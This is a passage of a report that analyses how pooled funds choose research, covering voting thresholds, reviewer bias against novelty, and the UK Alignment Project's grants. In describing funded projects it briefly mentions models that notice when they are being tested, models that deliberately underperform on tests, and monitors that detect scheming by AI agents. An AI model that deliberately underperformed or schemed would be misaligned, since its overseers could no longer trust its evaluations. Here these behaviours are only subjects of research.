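| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance for a good proposal | Chance for a bad proposal | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded |
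|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 23% | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.3% | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Separate funders support more than 11 times as many good proposals as the committee, but over half of what they support is bad. Lowering the requirement from two approvals to one adds about 8 good projects and 16 bad ones, so it is worthwhile if the benefit of a good project is more than twice the loss from a bad one. In most research, a failure loses little more than the grant money, while a success may be worth many times as much, which favours a low requirement. The case for a low requirement is weaker where a bad project can do harm, as AI safety research might if it helped developers build more dangerous systems.

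A majority rule also magnifies preferences that each member holds only moderately. Suppose each funder would accept a good conventional proposal with probability 0.6 and the unorthodox one with probability 0.2. If five funders decide separately, the conventional proposal has a 99% chance of being accepted by at least one of them, and the unorthodox one has a 67% chance. If they decide by majority vote, the chances fall to 68% and 6%, which makes the conventional proposal nearly twelve times as likely to be funded. In practice, a fund with money left over would relax its standards until it had spent its budget, but it would still fund the conventional proposals first.

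The 67% figure assumes that the applicant applies to all five funders. Someone with time for only two applications would have a 36% chance of success. A pool that accepts one application on behalf of all its members saves applicants the work of applying to each separately, but with a majority vote this would not make up for the lower chance of funding.

### When funders think alike

These figures also hold only if the funders judge independently, but they may read the same papers and consult the same experts. Suppose instead that half the time all five adopt one adviser's opinion, and that the adviser is as likely to accept each kind of proposal as a single funder is.

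| Funders' judgements | Good proposal, one approval needed | Good proposal, majority needed | Bad proposal, one approval needed | Bad proposal, majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 6% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Shared half the time | 44% | 13% | 14% | 3% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

If funders always think alike, pooling makes no difference, because applying to five of them separately gives an applicant no better chance than applying to one. A committee of such funders also adds no protection against bad proposals. Pooling therefore reduces the variety of research most when the funders would otherwise have disagreed.

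Some evidence suggests that funders have similar priorities. Madsen's doctoral dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), examines how competitive grants influence what scientists work on. One chapter, *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice*, covers 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders, and finds that private funders' priorities lined up with the research that public councils paid for. Merging such funders would lose less variety than the example with independent judges suggests. Their agreement might come from good shared evidence, but it might also come from consulting the same professors.

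Pooling may not replace any independent decisions. A small government with no AI specialists might give nothing if it had to run its own programme, so its contribution to a pool would add to the field's funding without removing another source. Donors can also keep their own programmes alongside the pool, as CGIAR's donors do. Applicants lose chances only to the extent that the pool takes money from programmes that would have made their own funding decisions.

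### How much agreement a joint decision needs

CGIAR's council looks for consensus, but not every pooled fund does. Gavi's board approved two vaccines in 2024 over the objection of a group of donors. Research agencies mostly rely on average scores, often followed by a panel meeting.

Averaging reviewers' scores can work against a proposal that one reviewer loves. A proposal scored 10, 3 and 3 averages 5.3 and loses to one that gets three 6s. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader criticise funding agencies for this in *Choose Your Moments*, arguing that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

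The best evidence that panel meetings affect which proposals are funded comes from a study of ten years of grant competitions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Franzoni co-wrote the study and describes it with Veugelers in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (2025). Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win a grant than conventional ones with the same score and budget in the same competition. The average success rate was 21.4%.

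That is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the fall from 67% to 6% in the example. The two figures measure different things, though, because the Danish study compared proposals before and after meetings at a single foundation, while the example compares one committee with five separate funders. A fair test would follow the same proposals through both arrangements, and none of the studies in this section did so.

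### Whether unusual proposals divide reviewers

Two business scholars, Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot, found that the more novel an idea is, the more people disagree about its value. Their five experiments, described in Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*, covered pitches from a television show for entrepreneurs, films at the Sundance festival, abstract art and unusual sandwiches. Johnson told the University of Utah that people take mixed reviews as a bad sign and withdraw their support, even though they should expect mixed reviews of anything new.

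None of these experiments used grant proposals, and the evidence from scientific peer review is mixed. Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reviews two relevant studies. In one, 605 experienced reviewers scored invented review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described riskier research. In the other, which covered 49 journals, reviewers disagreed about as much on novel papers as on other papers.

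A pool could still entrench established topics even if reviewers agreed about unusual proposals. If every reviewer were cautious and marked such a proposal down a little, the panel would reject it. Separate funders would also reject it if they shared that caution, so pooling would not be the cause in this case.

### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run as a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team invited ideas for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and received 150 proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, making 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it or who else was judging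 it.

Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the fraction of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A librarian had labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords. Assuming a linear relationship, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores.

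Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the penalty for novelty came mainly from the most novel fifth. Reviewers seem to have preferred moderate novelty.

This part of the study is less certain than the random assignment suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust for differences between proposals. They had the information to do this for only 689 of the pairs, and they could not rule out that very novel proposals were actually worse on average.

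The random assignment does support a second result, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference between the nearest and the furthest proposals was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. A neglected topic has few specialists, so its proposals may get gentler reviews, which would partly offset any penalty for being unfamiliar.

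Studies of real funding agencies mostly find a penalty for novelty too, though they usually measure the novelty of applicants' earlier papers, not their proposals. The European Research Council was founded to support risky research with large potential benefits, but *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) found that it was less likely to choose applicants with a history of novel work, especially those early in their careers. Young applicants at leading institutions escaped the penalty, according to Franzoni and Veugelers. Young scientists who were rejected also did less highly novel work afterwards, perhaps to prepare a safer application. A competition can therefore change what rejected applicants study, as it did in Sweden, where they moved toward the topic of the call.

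Switzerland's Sinergia programme, which was also meant to encourage unconventional work, produced a similar result. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *The Selectivity Patterns in Science Funding*, found that scientists who had published novel papers were more likely to apply than others but received lower ratings and won less often. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and that later papers reused. The sample was fairly small, at 255 applications, of which 114 succeeded, according to an account in Research Professional News.

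The NIH seems to prefer ideas of middling age. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a study that dated the main idea behind each paper in a large biomedical sample. Since the 2000s, the NIH has been less likely to support papers based on the newest or oldest ideas, which was not the case in the 1990s. Franzoni and Veugelers put the favoured age at 7 to 10 years. They also report that NIH grants whose results showed more risk-taking were 4% to 9.5% less likely to be renewed.

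It is harder to say whether these penalties are mistakes. Papers that combine ideas in new ways are more likely to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract few or no citations. Another study found that the most cited papers are largely conventional, with a small unusual element. If the same is true of proposals, reviewers who prefer moderate novelty may judge the typical proposal correctly but miss the rare one that matters most.

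All of these agencies are single funders, so their penalties did not arise from donors pooling money. A foundation that sends its proposals to an ordinary panel may be just as cautious as an international fund. Pooling makes things worse only if it reduces the number of panels an applicant can try, or adds donors who each want a safe result.

### Whether concentrated or targeted funding narrows research

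Research money is already concentrated. According to Madsen, studies in several countries found that about 10% of researchers and institutions receive 40% of the money, and 20–25% receive 70–80%. In biomedicine, the best-funded topics were already well established and had received a lot of funding before.

In the data on British and Danish grants, the range of topics was narrower where funding was more concentrated. The best-funded researchers worked mainly on topics and in disciplines that were already the most successful at winning grants. Targeted calls, in which funders name the topic, were also associated with less variety, and the research they funded overlapped with what scientists had proposed in open competitions. Officials who name a topic may often be choosing one that researchers have already made popular.

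These associations cannot show that concentration made the research narrower. A field with only a few promising lines of work would have concentrated funding and few topics even if its funders had chosen perfectly. Pooling could also reduce concentration among researchers. Some American scientists have held more than eight NIH grants at once, and separate funders may not notice or care that an applicant already has plenty of money from other sources. A single fund could track all its awards and limit how much any one person receives.

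### Ways to let a minority choose

Funders have tried several ways to support proposals that would lose under an average score or a majority vote. These trials mostly concern unusual projects rather than neglected topics, and few have measured results.

#### Programme managers who decide alone

Between 1990 and 2006, programme directors at the US National Science Foundation could award small exploratory grants without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that an evaluation found the scheme highly successful at producing transformative research. But the directors regularly spent only a small part of the money available to them, perhaps because a manager who decides alone takes all the blame if a project fails.

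ARPA-E, the energy agency that drew newcomers into its field, lets its programme directors choose which projects to fund. They read outside reviews but need not follow them. According to Wang, the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and this did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. This suggests that managers can overrule unenthusiastic reviewers without lowering standards. It does not show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have, because nobody funded the reviewers' preferred list for comparison.

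#### One reviewer's decisive vote

A "golden ticket" or wildcard lets a reviewer choose one proposal for funding, whatever the other reviewers think. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used this method since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. Under the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of an international panel rate each anonymous application independently. Each reviewer may cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one.

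Feliciani, in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that reviewers who vote before they know their colleagues' opinions may waste their wildcard on a proposal that would have won anyway. If they vote after the discussion, they may not dare to back something that everyone else has just criticised. He also expects the method to take many years to evaluate, because so few projects win only through a wildcard. His simulations with co-authors suggest that wildcards could reduce the penalty for novelty, but the published research on the Villum scheme so far consists of interviews and surveys.

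Wang tested the idea behind the ticket using reviewers' scores for 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared several ways of choosing extra papers the conference could have accepted each year, up to 10% of the number it did accept. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing papers with a lone enthusiast did about as well as choosing at random.

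This is a serious objection to the claim that a lone supporter usually knows something the others have missed. The study comes from a field close to AI safety and, unlike most studies of peer review, follows the work that reviewers rejected. But none of its reviewers used a real ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket to use might choose more carefully, or know things that a score doesn't convey. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the papers, and he measured average citations, while the ticket's supporters hope for rare, very large successes.

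#### Lotteries among fundable proposals

Lotteries have a stronger rationale, because reviewers are poor at ranking good proposals. The review *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) concludes that reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones but have more trouble identifying the best. In an Australian study that Wang describes, 59% of funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with a different set of reviewers. In 2009, extra money let one NIH institute fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off, and their citations per dollar were not detectably different from those of 458 grants above it.

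*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes how the foundation introduced a lottery for junior fellowship applications near the funding line. The Novo Nordisk Foundation began a three-year trial combining committee selection with a draw in programmes that make up about 10% of its research project funding, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. New Zealand's Health Research Council allocates funding in one of its schemes by ballot after reviewers have filtered the applications, and about twice as many applicants favour this as oppose it.

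A lottery gives an unusual proposal the same chance as a favourite once both have passed the quality test. It does not help a proposal that fails the test because reviewers dislike it. If 5% of the fundable proposals concern a neglected topic, that topic will also get only about 5% of the grants. A lottery can therefore keep reviewers from narrowing the field further, but it cannot move researchers toward topics on which few of them apply.

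#### Money set aside

A reserved budget can favour a neglected topic because its proposals then compete only with each other. Reserves for risky research have been tiny. The NIH's four special programmes for such research make up about 0.15% of its spending on outside research, and only about 5% of applicants succeed. Franzoni and Veugelers favour separate competitions because excellent but conventional proposals otherwise crowd out bolder ones, which they think happened at the European Research Council. They warn that panels in separate competitions still need clear instructions, or they will pick the same safe proposals as before.

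Reserving money for topics is difficult because someone has to choose them. If a majority of the pool's members has to approve the list, a topic that most of them undervalue will be left out when the list is drawn up instead of later. A consensus statement as broad as the ones on AI safety wouldn't determine which topics to choose either. A fund could let each member of its scientific panel name one topic to receive a small share of the budget. If donors named the topics themselves, they would be earmarking their contributions.

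Reserved money can also go to weak proposals when few researchers work on the chosen topic. The fund could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard and carrying unspent money over to the next year, which would give researchers time to prepare.

### Pooling money without pooling judgement

A pooled fund could use any of these methods, because the number of donors does not determine how many people must agree on each grant.

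| | One shared judgement | Several independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **One budget** | A committee decides every grant by majority | Any of five managers can approve a grant |
| **Separate budgets** | Five donors follow the same adviser | Five donors choose for themselves |

Suppose five donors each put $10 million into a fund, which gives five managers $10 million each to spend. If the managers judge independently, a good unorthodox proposal has the same 67% chance of being funded as it would with five separate donors, and a bad one has the same 23% chance. Applicants write one proposal instead of five. The donors still share an office, a set of accounts and a view of the whole field, and they can choose managers who disagree. Donors who keep their money separate but rely on the same adviser would have less variety of judgement than this fund.

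Delegation within a pooled fund lasts only if the donors do not intervene. Sah and Stiglitz considered the objection that a central body can always delegate, and so must do at least as well as a decentralised one. They answered that a body with the right to intervene is also obliged to do so when necessary, and must gather the information to know when that is. It will behave like a set of separate decision-makers only if it has firmly committed not to intervene. Governments may find such a commitment especially hard, since ministers have to defend a failed grant that most of the fund's members never wanted.

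A charter could make the commitment more credible by fixing the managers' budgets for several years and limiting the board's veto to cases of fraud, legal problems or serious danger. Donors who still find this too risky could require two approvals out of five. In the example, this rule gives a good but unorthodox proposal a 26% chance of approval, more than four times its chance under a majority vote, and lets through about 2% of bad proposals.

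## The pooled funds that already pay for AI safety research

Members of a pool can also let one member make most of the decisions about which research to fund. The Alignment Project, probably the largest joint fund for AI safety research, works roughly this way. Governments, companies and foundations contribute, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's science department, wrote the list of topics and drew up the shortlist. Two smaller efforts, an industry fund and a pledge by several governments, named their topics in advance.

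### Who gave what to the Alignment Project

AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the founding members: public bodies in Britain and Canada, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and three private funders (Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund). OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three more private funders joined in February 2026. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the total reached £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the extra £12 million.

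These sums are large for the field but small for a government. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project started with about $20 million. But ARIA, a British agency in the coalition, had already put £59 million into its own safety programme, more than twice what the whole coalition has raised.

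Only some of the individual contributions are public.

| Contributor | Amount | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Any project that the fund's reviewers have approved |
| Canada | Up to C$1 million (about £0.5 million) | Canadian research |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in credits | Cloud computing |
| Private investors | Not itemised | Shares in companies that work on alignment |
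| Other donors | Not itemised | Depends on the donor |

It isn't clear how much of the £27 million is cash. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, described the Amazon credits as an addition to the opening £15 million, but neither of the government's announcements separates the two. If the total includes all the credits, at most £22 million is cash. That maximum would be lower if Microsoft also gave computing time, or if the total counts the computing that Transformer expected from Anthropic. OpenAI's and Canada's contributions, the only cash amounts in the table, make up less than a quarter of the total.

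### Partly a common pot

The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund in the United Nations' sense, because some of the money stays with individual donors. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that a winning university signs its agreement with "the funder(s)". Only some funders accept applications from companies. Researchers' freedom to publish or sell their results can also depend on who funds them.

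Canada's share works much like the virtual common pots in European research, where each country pays only its own winners. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year and may get a second. CIFAR, the research organisation that manages this money, counts all four among the 16 projects in its own national programme. The average grant across the fund's 60 projects was £450,000, if the whole £27 million went to them. The Canadian projects may cost less because they lean toward theory and statistics, but CIFAR's C$1 million would allow only about £135,000 for each of the four even if it were all spent on them.

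The fund is more flexible than a European virtual pot because British money can go abroad. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), Britain's science department is paying for five researchers at the institute in Tübingen, Germany, to work full time on a project for two years. A strong proposal that ranked fifth among the Canadian ones could therefore still have been funded.

OpenAI's contribution looks the most like core money. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund pay for more projects that reviewers have already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, another member of the coalition, helps administer the grant. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. But OpenAI knew what kind of fund it was joining and could have stayed out if it disliked the topics.

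Other donors may have more say over grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A selection board draws on these reviews to make the final decisions, but the guidance does not name the board's members or explain how they vote. A donor that dislikes a proposal might be able to block it, or might only be able to refuse to pay for it. If donors can only refuse to pay, a proposal keeps several independent chances of approval, which it would lose under a majority vote.

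AISI also runs grant programmes without the coalition, and they work in nearly the same way. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, with awards of up to £200,000, in which AISI's staff help shortlisted applicants revise their proposals. In the Alignment Project, the other donors have mostly added money, and much less independent judgement, to a process that AISI was already using.

### Who chose the topics

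UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad questions for the fund: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It then lists priority areas under each discipline that might contribute, including information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic and game theory, learning theory, and cognitive science. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* also lists benchmark design. An outside reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

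UK AISI emphasised theory deliberately, and it has stated the steering hypothesis about as clearly as any fund has. When it introduced the list to other alignment researchers, it said it had focused on areas that it thought the safety community "currently underrates". Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wanted to bring in more specialists in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety (Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

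However, AISI published no measure of neglect to support its choice. It also admitted that some areas on the list were much more detailed than others because its own teams and their collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions, for example, concerned how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check. AISI warned applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance and promised to fill in the other areas later. Even so, a researcher new to the field would find it easier to write a proposal on a topic with a list of open problems and recent papers than on one with only a short paragraph. A fund can therefore favour its staff's subjects without rejecting proposals on other topics.

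Applicants could also propose topics not on the list. AISI suggested that they look for ideas in the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic (one of the fund's donors) and Redwood Research (a safety non-profit). All three are established in the field, so newcomers who took this advice would probably have moved toward work already under way.

UK AISI says seven outside advisers are meant to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. Their fields largely match the priority list. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are theoretical computer scientists, and both praised the fund's search for provable guarantees. Marcelo Mattar and Sydney Levine study how people think. Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter work on machine learning, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research.

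Two of the advisers have other ties to the fund. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant in the first round, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward, and under its guidance the advisers have no formal role in choosing grants.

There is little evidence that donors took control of the research agenda. OpenAI and Microsoft joined about five months after applications closed, too late to influence the topics or the shortlist. Anthropic and Amazon were members from the start and could have had some influence, but a company trying to direct outside researchers toward its own products would probably not have started with complexity theory.

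OpenAI supports this kind of work for a different reason. It argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers should explore ideas that might matter if today's main methods stop working. This division of labour is sensible if companies neglect theory. But it leaves the study of the most capable models to the companies that build them, and a grant for theory doesn't help outsiders examine those models.

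### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 of the applicants, about one in eight, to submit full proposals, and 60 of those won grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

For the first stage, applicants described the problem and their plan in up to 500 words, their deliverables in another 500 and their budget in 200. They also listed five relevant publications or other results. AISI's research sponsors, the staff who would later advise the finalists, judged the quality of these proposals. The timetable gave them about a week between the deadline and the announcement of the shortlist, although they could have started reading earlier.

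About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came in the first stage, where AISI's staff had the most influence. The assessment panel, which was independent of the sponsors, saw only the remaining proposals. If the fund has a bias for or against neglected topics, it probably arose in the first stage.

The sponsors looked for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and a team that could deliver. UK AISI told applicants they had to pass on all five, though it also said reviewers would judge first-stage proposals "holistically". Unusual proposals may do better under holistic review. If a proposal has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the chance of passing just one test falls to 40%, perhaps because the applicant has never published on AI, the overall chance falls to about 16%. A reviewer who judges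 the proposal as a whole can let its originality make up for the missing publication record.

AISI's rules encouraged newcomers in some ways and discouraged them in others. In its guidance, AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, and it offered to match independent researchers with a host institution. But it also asked for a record of relevant work and warned career changers that they were less likely to win approval without one. The grants could not pay for training, one of the main costs of changing fields, because AISI expected teams to have the skills they needed already.

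After the first stage, each finalist worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the research plan, risks and budget. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel, saying this would avoid "advocacy bias". The sponsors' help is probably most valuable to newcomers, who may have a good method but not know which safety problems it could solve. It also lets AISI's staff influence what newcomers study. For example, an economist might propose a question nobody at AISI had considered, then after a month of advice submit one that AISI's researchers already understood. Comparing the first and final versions of the 101 proposals would show how often this happened.

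The grants are short. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or as little as four months for those it funded directly. A grant could support a doctoral student but was not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. AISI normally pays each month after the work is done, and the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. In studies of ordinary grants, many researchers returned to their earlier subjects when the money ran out, so these terms seem better suited to trying out an idea than to starting a new career.

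### What the known projects study

Announcements from AISI, CIFAR, the ELLIS Institute and Stanford University describe ten of the 60 projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two of them.

| Lead researchers | Topic | Field |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe from the outset | AI safety |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that notice when they are being tested | AI safety |
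| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economics |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Training methods with more predictable results | Physics |
| Kahn | Physics data for testing theories of how AI learns | Physics |
| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training causes misalignment | Management science and engineering |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Data that reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics and engineering |
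| Jin | Guarantees for groups of AI agents | AI |
| Kong | Whether further training can correct resistant behaviour | Statistics and AI |
| Jiang | Estimating the rate of very rare failures | Statistics and AI |

Two of the ten projects went to teams that already specialised in safety. Three went to economists and physicists, who look like the newcomers AISI hoped for. The other five are harder to classify, because a statistician or AI researcher may have published on safety for years without having it in a job title. Classifying them properly would require checking each person's earlier papers, the method used in the studies of British and Swedish grants.

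These projects are not a random sample. AISI picked three to show the range of the portfolio, which would favour eminent people from unexpected fields, and the rest are known because an employer or national funder publicised them. The other 50 projects could include a much larger share of established safety researchers.

At least three of the ten fall in areas where Delaney, Guest and Williams found few papers from the leading AI companies. Jin studies groups of AI agents, the area with the strongest evidence of neglect. LawZero is designing a system to be safe from the outset. The team in Tübingen plans to publish methods for training models to have particular flaws, so that others can study those flaws. It will also study models that deliberately underperform on tests, a subject companies have some reason to avoid.

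The theoretical projects do worse on the other measure, the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues. The experts ranked machine learning theory near the bottom, and the work of Silverstein and Ganguli, and of Van Roy, seems to fall in that area. Kahn's project could rank near the bottom because it is theoretical, or near the top because it asks how AI systems change as they grow. The experts' favourite area was forecasting which abilities appear as models grow.

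However, a low score for theory in that survey doesn't show that AISI is wrong. The safety community would give theory a low score if it underrates theory, as AISI believes, or if theory really is unpromising. To tell which, an evaluator would need evidence other than the community's opinion, such as whether methods that began as theory later worked on real models. The fund's first projects are too recent to provide it.

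Applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 winning projects came from eight, according to the UK government. The fund may have concentrated its money in places that already had strong AI research, but if most of the applications also came from those eight countries, the drop is weak evidence about how the fund chose projects. Counts of applications by country would settle the question.

### No second round so far

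In February 2026, the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason, and no second round appears to have been announced since.

Some of the first projects will have ended by early 2027. Their researchers can apply elsewhere, but one large round followed by a gap gives a newcomer little reason to hire a student or give up other work. The gap also delays feedback that a fund needs. AISI had promised to develop the less detailed parts of its agenda in later versions, and a second competition would have shown whether adding detail brought in more proposals.

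A single funder can also cancel a round, so this is not necessarily a weakness of pooling. But the Alignment Project raised its money for one round and added more during that round. A fund with multi-year pledges, like those made to Gavi or the Global Fund, could have told researchers when to expect the next competition.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began with more than $10 million committed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The fund was to support independent researchers around the world. The four companies were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

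The AI Safety Fund made targeted calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images or sound generated by AI). Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients in these areas received more than $5 million, about half of the original commitment. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, won money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their outward behaviour. The California Institute of Technology won a grant to detect dangerous proteins that imitate known ones.

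The fund's priorities are close to the opposite of the Alignment Project's. Most of the fund's topics overlap with the areas rated highest in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which the leading companies also study. On an optimistic reading, the fund paid independent researchers to check risks that nobody should leave to the companies alone. It could also have added to work on topics that the companies already understood and preferred. The choice of Apollo Research, already well known for this kind of work, fits both readings.

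Because the fund named its topics before anyone applied, the number of applications can't show what researchers would have proposed on their own. A better test would be whether its grants produced results that companies had not published or would have preferred not to publish. Medical research on industry sponsorship suggests looking especially for findings that could hurt the sponsors' products.

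### The safety institutes' pledge

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, according to *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The source gives only the total, so the pledge may have been separate national commitments rather than a pooled fund.

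The funders chose the topic before researchers could propose anything. Deepfakes were already hurting people, and governments with very different views about future AI could agree that they were a problem. At the same meeting, the American commerce secretary warned of possible human extinction, but the research money went to the more familiar harm. One would expect this if joint decisions favour topics that every member recognises. It may also have been a reasonable use of $11 million, since stopping fraud is useful whether or not forecasts about future AI prove correct.

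The AI Safety Fund's call on synthetic content covered some of the same topics, although the two joint funds had different donors. Neither fund had a call on the safety of many interacting AI systems. With so few funds, these similarities could be a coincidence. They do show that creating more pools won't produce more variety if their members start from the same concerns.

### The United Nations' proposed fund

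The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI is sometimes mentioned alongside these efforts, but its purpose is to give poorer countries at least a basic ability to use and adapt AI. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a fund in September 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". At $3 billion, the Global Fund would be about 80 times the size of the Alignment Project.

According to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the money would go toward computing power, reliable electricity, data in local languages, models that countries can adapt, people with the skills to use them, and national plans. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The report sorts countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build advanced models.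 It argues that the poorest will depend on aid, philanthropy or their own taxes because private investors expect too little return there.

None of the $3 billion would pay for research on making AI systems safe, but some of it could help indirectly. The report recommends that governments learn how to regulate AI, and a country with computing power and trained researchers could eventually compete for safety grants. That might add to the eight countries whose researchers won money from the Alignment Project. In July 2025, the Secretary-General submitted the financing options to the UN General Assembly for consideration, with all contributions to be voluntary.

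### What the funds could measure

The funds have clearly paid for some work on topics that companies had not been studying. No one has yet measured whether the funds led anyone to switch to those topics or changed the field as a whole. AISI already has much of the information needed to find out.

Every applicant to the Alignment Project had to choose the priority area that best matched the proposal, so AISI could count applications, finalists and winners in each area without reclassifying anything. Comparing an area's share of applications with its share of grants would show whether the selection helped or hurt it. For example, the selection would have helped a little-studied area that supplied 5% of the applications and received 10% of the grants. If an area drew hardly any applications, no change in reviewing could fix that shortage.

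The 41 finalists who lost are a good comparison group for the 60 who won. Both groups had a sponsor's help, so a later difference between them would come mainly from the grant and from whatever made the panel prefer the winners. In Sweden, rejected applicants moved toward a call's topic as much as winners did. If the same happened here, the competition may have influenced more than 800 teams, although some would have moved toward safety anyway. It would be even more useful to follow the projects that OpenAI's late contribution made possible, because they show what the fund buys with additional money.

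Displacement will be harder to detect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on one stage of training AI models, credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The second grant may have made the work larger, or it may have paid for something the first would have covered. Applicants had to declare any other funding, so AISI could check how many of its winners already had support from the field's main philanthropic donor. If many did, that would suggest the fund was adding to established programmes.

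In the paper, researchers also used AI to develop ideas and run experiments under their supervision. As this becomes normal, the number of people working on a topic will be a less reliable measure of how much research it receives, so evaluators will also have to measure computing power and results.

To measure the fund's effect on the whole field, someone would have to track safety research topics from before the fund began. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* could serve as a baseline because it includes a spreadsheet of research agendas and the papers published under each. Matching the 60 grants to those agendas would show how many went to crowded ones. Repeating the review in 2027 could show whether the theoretical areas had grown, though new models and much larger donors will also have influenced the field by then.

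## The arguments for and against a larger pooled fund for AI safety

The Alignment Project has raised £27 million, and the most ambitious proposals for international AI research bodies would spend about a thousand times that. Under most of these proposals, the bodies would build AI systems as well as make them safe. The proposals cover membership and computing power in detail, but cover who would choose the research topics in less detail.

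### Who would choose the topics

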